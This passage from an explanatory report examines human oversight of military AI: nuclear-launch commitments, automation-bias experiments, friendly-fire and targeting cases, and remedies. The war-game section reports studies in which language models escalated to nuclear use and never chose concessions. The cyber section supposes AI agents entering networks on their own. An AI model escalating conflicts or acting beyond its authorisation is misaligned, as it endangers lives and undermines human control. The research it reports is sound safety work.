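| General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Recommendation to states |
| India, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement at the UN |
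| US Senate bill, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Not yet law |

The First Committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China is not on that list and must have abstained, since RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained.

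The United States, Britain and France therefore voted against a resolution that cites their own promises with approval. The resolution also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, makes a "demand" of nuclear-armed states, and covers whole communication systems as well as the final decision. Any of these could explain a vote against it, so the votes do not show that the three countries want machines to launch missiles.

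In October 2026, India told the UN's First Committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans* reports. At a meeting on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep these weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

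Most of these commitments require only a human in the loop. A president could keep the promise that Biden and Xi made by personally ordering a launch, even after reading a warning that AI had assembled from faulty sensor data. The British and French wording is better because it also covers the actions that inform a decision. The General Assembly's resolution also covers the systems that carry warnings and orders, and its preamble mentions automation bias and shorter response times.

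A president might have under ten minutes to study a warning of a missile attack and decide how to respond, because a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and less from a submarine near the coast. But a country with nuclear submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack, so it risks less by waiting than a ship under missile attack does. A country whose few weapons sit at known bases has a stronger reason to act quickly, which makes a false alarm there especially dangerous.

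### The nuclear clause in the US defence bill

The Senate committee's bill would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association reports that three House members (two Democrats and a Republican) and a Democratic senator sought a similar ban in 2023. The committee's bill does not ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed such a ban in a separate bill in June 2026. The committee's clause would therefore protect the decision to launch more than the information used to make it.

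Congress already has a weaker provision in place. In the fiscal 2025 defence law, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires human action. This provision is a statement of policy, while the new clause would be a prohibition.

The clause had not become law by mid-November, when House and Senate negotiators were still working on a compromise that could keep or drop it. In July, a motion to begin debate in the full Senate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. MeriTalk reports that the House passed its own version by 219 to 206, while Greenberg Traurig gives the vote as 216 to 212.

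### Does the same reasoning cover cyber operations?

Humans usually have to make an informed decision about a cyber operation before it starts. In January 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes, disrupting cash machines and an emergency call centre. It used no AI, and nobody has shown that a government released it. But an officer who learned of a similar operation 15 minutes after it began would have been too late to prevent most of the infections.

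An AI agent on a single network may work more slowly, but a person still cannot follow everything it does. At one action every five seconds, a 15-hour run like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy would take about 11,000 actions, and a person who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. It makes more sense for the agent to ask for approval at a few important points, such as before it enters a new organisation's network, deletes or changes anything, or touches equipment that controls electricity or water.

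The escalation argument is even stronger for AI cyber agents than for conventional weapons. A government that finds an intruder in its missile-warning network cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to disable the network before an attack. If an agent entered that network on its own, the state that deployed it might not even know why its rival's forces were on alert. States should therefore bar their agents from nuclear command and warning networks unless a senior official has approved the specific operation.

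Accountability also matters more when an operation is secret, because outsiders may never learn it happened. The state needs its own record of who released the agent and what that person knew about where it could spread. The moral argument adds little because most cyber operations kill nobody, but it would apply if an agent cut power to a hospital on its own.

Defending one's own network is closer to missile defence. Software that disconnects an infected computer within a second may cut off an innocent user, but an administrator can restore the connection a few minutes later. Sending an AI agent to disable the computers used in the attack is much riskier. They may belong to a hospital that the attacker has also hacked, so a person should check who owns them first.

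## Does human oversight work in practice?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's errors, but nobody has published a reliable measure of how many they catch in real targeting. In experiments, people sometimes follow wrong advice from AI and sometimes ignore correct advice. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education, so oversight can probably be improved. How well oversight works also depends on how much time and information reviewers have.

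### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, such as approving a recommended target that is really a bakery. It can also cause errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. For example, a radar operator who has stopped watching the screen may miss an aircraft that the software did not flag.

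People make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgment. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

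More accurate machines can make automation bias worse. An officer who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds of this task:

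1. The participant had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile.
2. A "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, suggested an answer. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.
3. The participant kept or changed the original answer.

Some rounds gave no advice, for comparison. When people did get advice, they changed their answers 23 per cent of the time.

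People who knew a little about AI were the most easily swayed by it. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who were less skilled at the task were also more easily swayed. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

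Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. These figures show how strongly advice influences people, not how often it misleads them. The estimate for AI experts is uncertain because only 25 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by looking at the aircraft.

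Wrong AI advice led the cadets to change their answers an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often in response to a well-tested adviser as to one still in testing, whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. How well the adviser had been tested made little difference to the civilians.

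Training may explain the difference, but the experiment does not prove it. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became much more familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because recognising aircraft does not require knowledge of AI. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the earlier experiment found that knowledge of AI affects how much people trust its advice.

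Cadets and civilians each failed to switch to correct AI advice (algorithm aversion) in about 45 per cent of the rounds analysed. This probably overstates their distrust, because the number of rounds suggests that the figure includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Both experiments may understate automation bias in real targeting because participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. An officer reviewing a list of targets usually sees the software's answer first. The cadets also took a median of only 12 minutes to complete the test, while a real reviewer may work through recommendations for a whole shift.

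### An invented list of 1,000 targets

In a hypothetical example, software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors leaves 10 wrong targets on the list, and one who catches 20 per cent leaves 80.

Time and information could explain that difference. Suppose 20 of the errors are obvious from the recommendation itself, such as coordinates in the middle of a lake. Another 40 are visible only in a recent photograph, and 30 only in other records, such as a list of schools. The last 10 are impossible for anyone to find.

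| Time per target | What the reviewer sees | Wrong targets left | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The recommendation | 80 | Under 6 hours |
| 3 minutes | The recommendation and a recent photograph | 40 | 50 hours |
| 15 minutes | The recommendation, a photograph and other records | 10 | 250 hours |
| 15 minutes | The recommendation | 80 | 250 hours |

The last row shows that extra time is useless if the reviewer has nothing else to look at. A photograph is also of little use to someone with only 20 seconds. Ten officers on eight-hour shifts would need just over three days to run the most thorough check on the whole list. A commander who wanted the list in one day would need 32 officers, or could reserve that check for targets in towns.

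Better software doesn't necessarily reduce the number of wrong strikes. Suppose a new version makes only 50 errors, but reviewers trust it more and catch only 20 per cent of them. The list still contains 40 wrong targets, as many as the old version left after the three-minute check.

Armies are using AI partly to do targeting with fewer people. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Many of the jobs no longer needed probably involved moving information around rather than checking it, but fewer people are left to notice a mistake.

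### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The Patriot system's role in the first shootdown is well established. According to the British defence ministry's 2004 accident report, the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal that checks whether it is friendly, probably because its equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when it changed course.

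Automation bias was less clearly to blame. The crew had little other information, so even a sceptical officer might have fired. Their training had also focused on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, set off by an error in an automated aid and made easier by an established practice of defaulting to automated settings.

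It would also have helped the crew to know how rare real missiles were. A Pentagon advisory board later pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Even a small error rate could therefore produce more false alarms than real ones.

### Target recommendations in Gaza

The Israeli army acknowledges using targeting software in Gaza, but its account of how analysts check the results conflicts with what intelligence officers told the magazine *+972*. In April 2024 six unnamed officers said that a system called Lavender had listed up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

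The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders cannot confirm the allegation or the denial without the army's records.

Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by the Washington Post. They argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this argument in a footnote without setting out the evidence, so it doesn't settle the dispute. If they are right, commanders knowingly accepted a certain risk of error, and the problem was not automation bias. To reduce that risk, commanders would have to require stronger evidence, because training analysts to be more sceptical would do little.

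### The school in Minab

The school that American forces hit in Minab stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, according to NDTV, and American targeting data reportedly still labelled the school a military facility.

Public evidence does not establish that AI selected or recommended the school. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the war to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Those reports describe the campaign as a whole, so they do not show what happened in Minab. A planner working by hand from the same outdated data could have made the same mistake.

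AI could still have contributed indirectly if the faster pace left people less time to check each target. AI could also have helped prevent the strike. NDTV reports that targeting experts suggest using software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for human review. A map showing a school would not prove that the building was still a school, but it would give an officer a reason to check again.

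### War games played by language models

Language models can also advise commanders on strategy. Researchers have had models play war games to see what kind of advice human overseers might have to question.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes an early test in which eight copies of the same model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days. The models could choose from 27 types of action, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. Most escalated even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

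Newer models also escalated in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets, were used in 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step that the game's random accidents turned into full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

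GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of games without one. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of different crisis scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline may not be restrained in a crisis.

Models chose nuclear weapons much less often when they answered one question at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, about half of them crises that could escalate. In those crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. They chose nuclear use itself less than 2 per cent of the time.

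Part of the gap between 95 per cent and 2 per cent arises because the first figure is a share of games and the second is a share of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the models and the pressure built into Payne's scenarios.

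Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and shuffled the answer options. On the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the model might have answered differently. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

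Simulations may mislead for several reasons:

- **The rules may reward escalation.** Every one of Payne's games had a winner, and GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models after showing restraint.
- **The instructions may encourage it.** Some of Payne's scenarios told a model that its opportunity might not come again.
- **The choices are limited.** The models in Jensen and colleagues' test could not ask for more information or consult an ally.
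- **The results lack a human comparison.** Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues put people through the same test, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more cautious.

Jensen and colleagues cite one earlier war game that did include national-security experts. In its simulated crisis between the United States and China, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'. But none of these studies tested whether an officer would follow a model's advice, so they provide evidence about the errors a reviewer might face but not about how many the reviewer would catch.

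### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Independent checking** has the best support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make people question the machine's output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An army could have officers judge a sample of targets before they see the software's recommendations, as participants did in the experiments. Doing this for every target would lose much of the time the software saves.

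The West Point results give some support to training. However, a short introductory course might do harm, since people with a little knowledge of AI were the most easily swayed in the nine-country experiment. That experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, so it can't show that a course would have this effect. Training should include practice with wrong recommendations, which the Patriot crew apparently lacked.

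The evidence on **displayed uncertainty** is indirect. The cadets paid attention to how well tested an adviser was, but they did not see a confidence score for each answer. Software could run the same question through a language model several times and show the officer how often the answers agreed. This would reveal inconsistency, but not an error the model repeats every time.

Limiting the pace of decisions makes sense when a reviewer has something useful to check. In the Tornado case, a short delay would probably have prevented the shootdown. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the change can't be attributed to time alone. Neither aircraft experiment tested a limit on how many targets an officer may approve per hour.

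Logs can show how long reviewers spend on each target and how often they reject one, though they cannot stop a bad strike. In Gaza, such records could help settle the dispute over whether reviews took as little as 20 seconds. An army could also measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding known false targets to their lists and removing them before anyone could attack. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to test security staff.

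**Independent testing** can find faults before a system is used, but it should cover the reviewers as well as the software. In the invented example, testing only the software would reveal the 100 wrong targets but not whether reviewers would fail to remove 10 of them or 80. Jensen and colleagues add that a model may behave differently once an organisation adds its own instructions, documents and tools, so testers should examine the complete system. None of the studies discussed here measured whether independent testing reduces wrongful strikes.

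Little experimental evidence supports the **power to suspend a system**, but the Patriot case shows why it could matter. Only ten days passed between the two shootdowns, so a long investigation could not have prevented the second. Suspending every Patriot battery would have left troops exposed to Iraqi missiles. A narrower order could have stopped crews from firing at supposed radar-homing missiles without confirmation from a second source, while letting them keep defending against ballistic missiles. Suspension also depends on someone watching for errors after deployment, and officials on three of the ten Pentagon projects in the October audit did not know whether anyone would do this.
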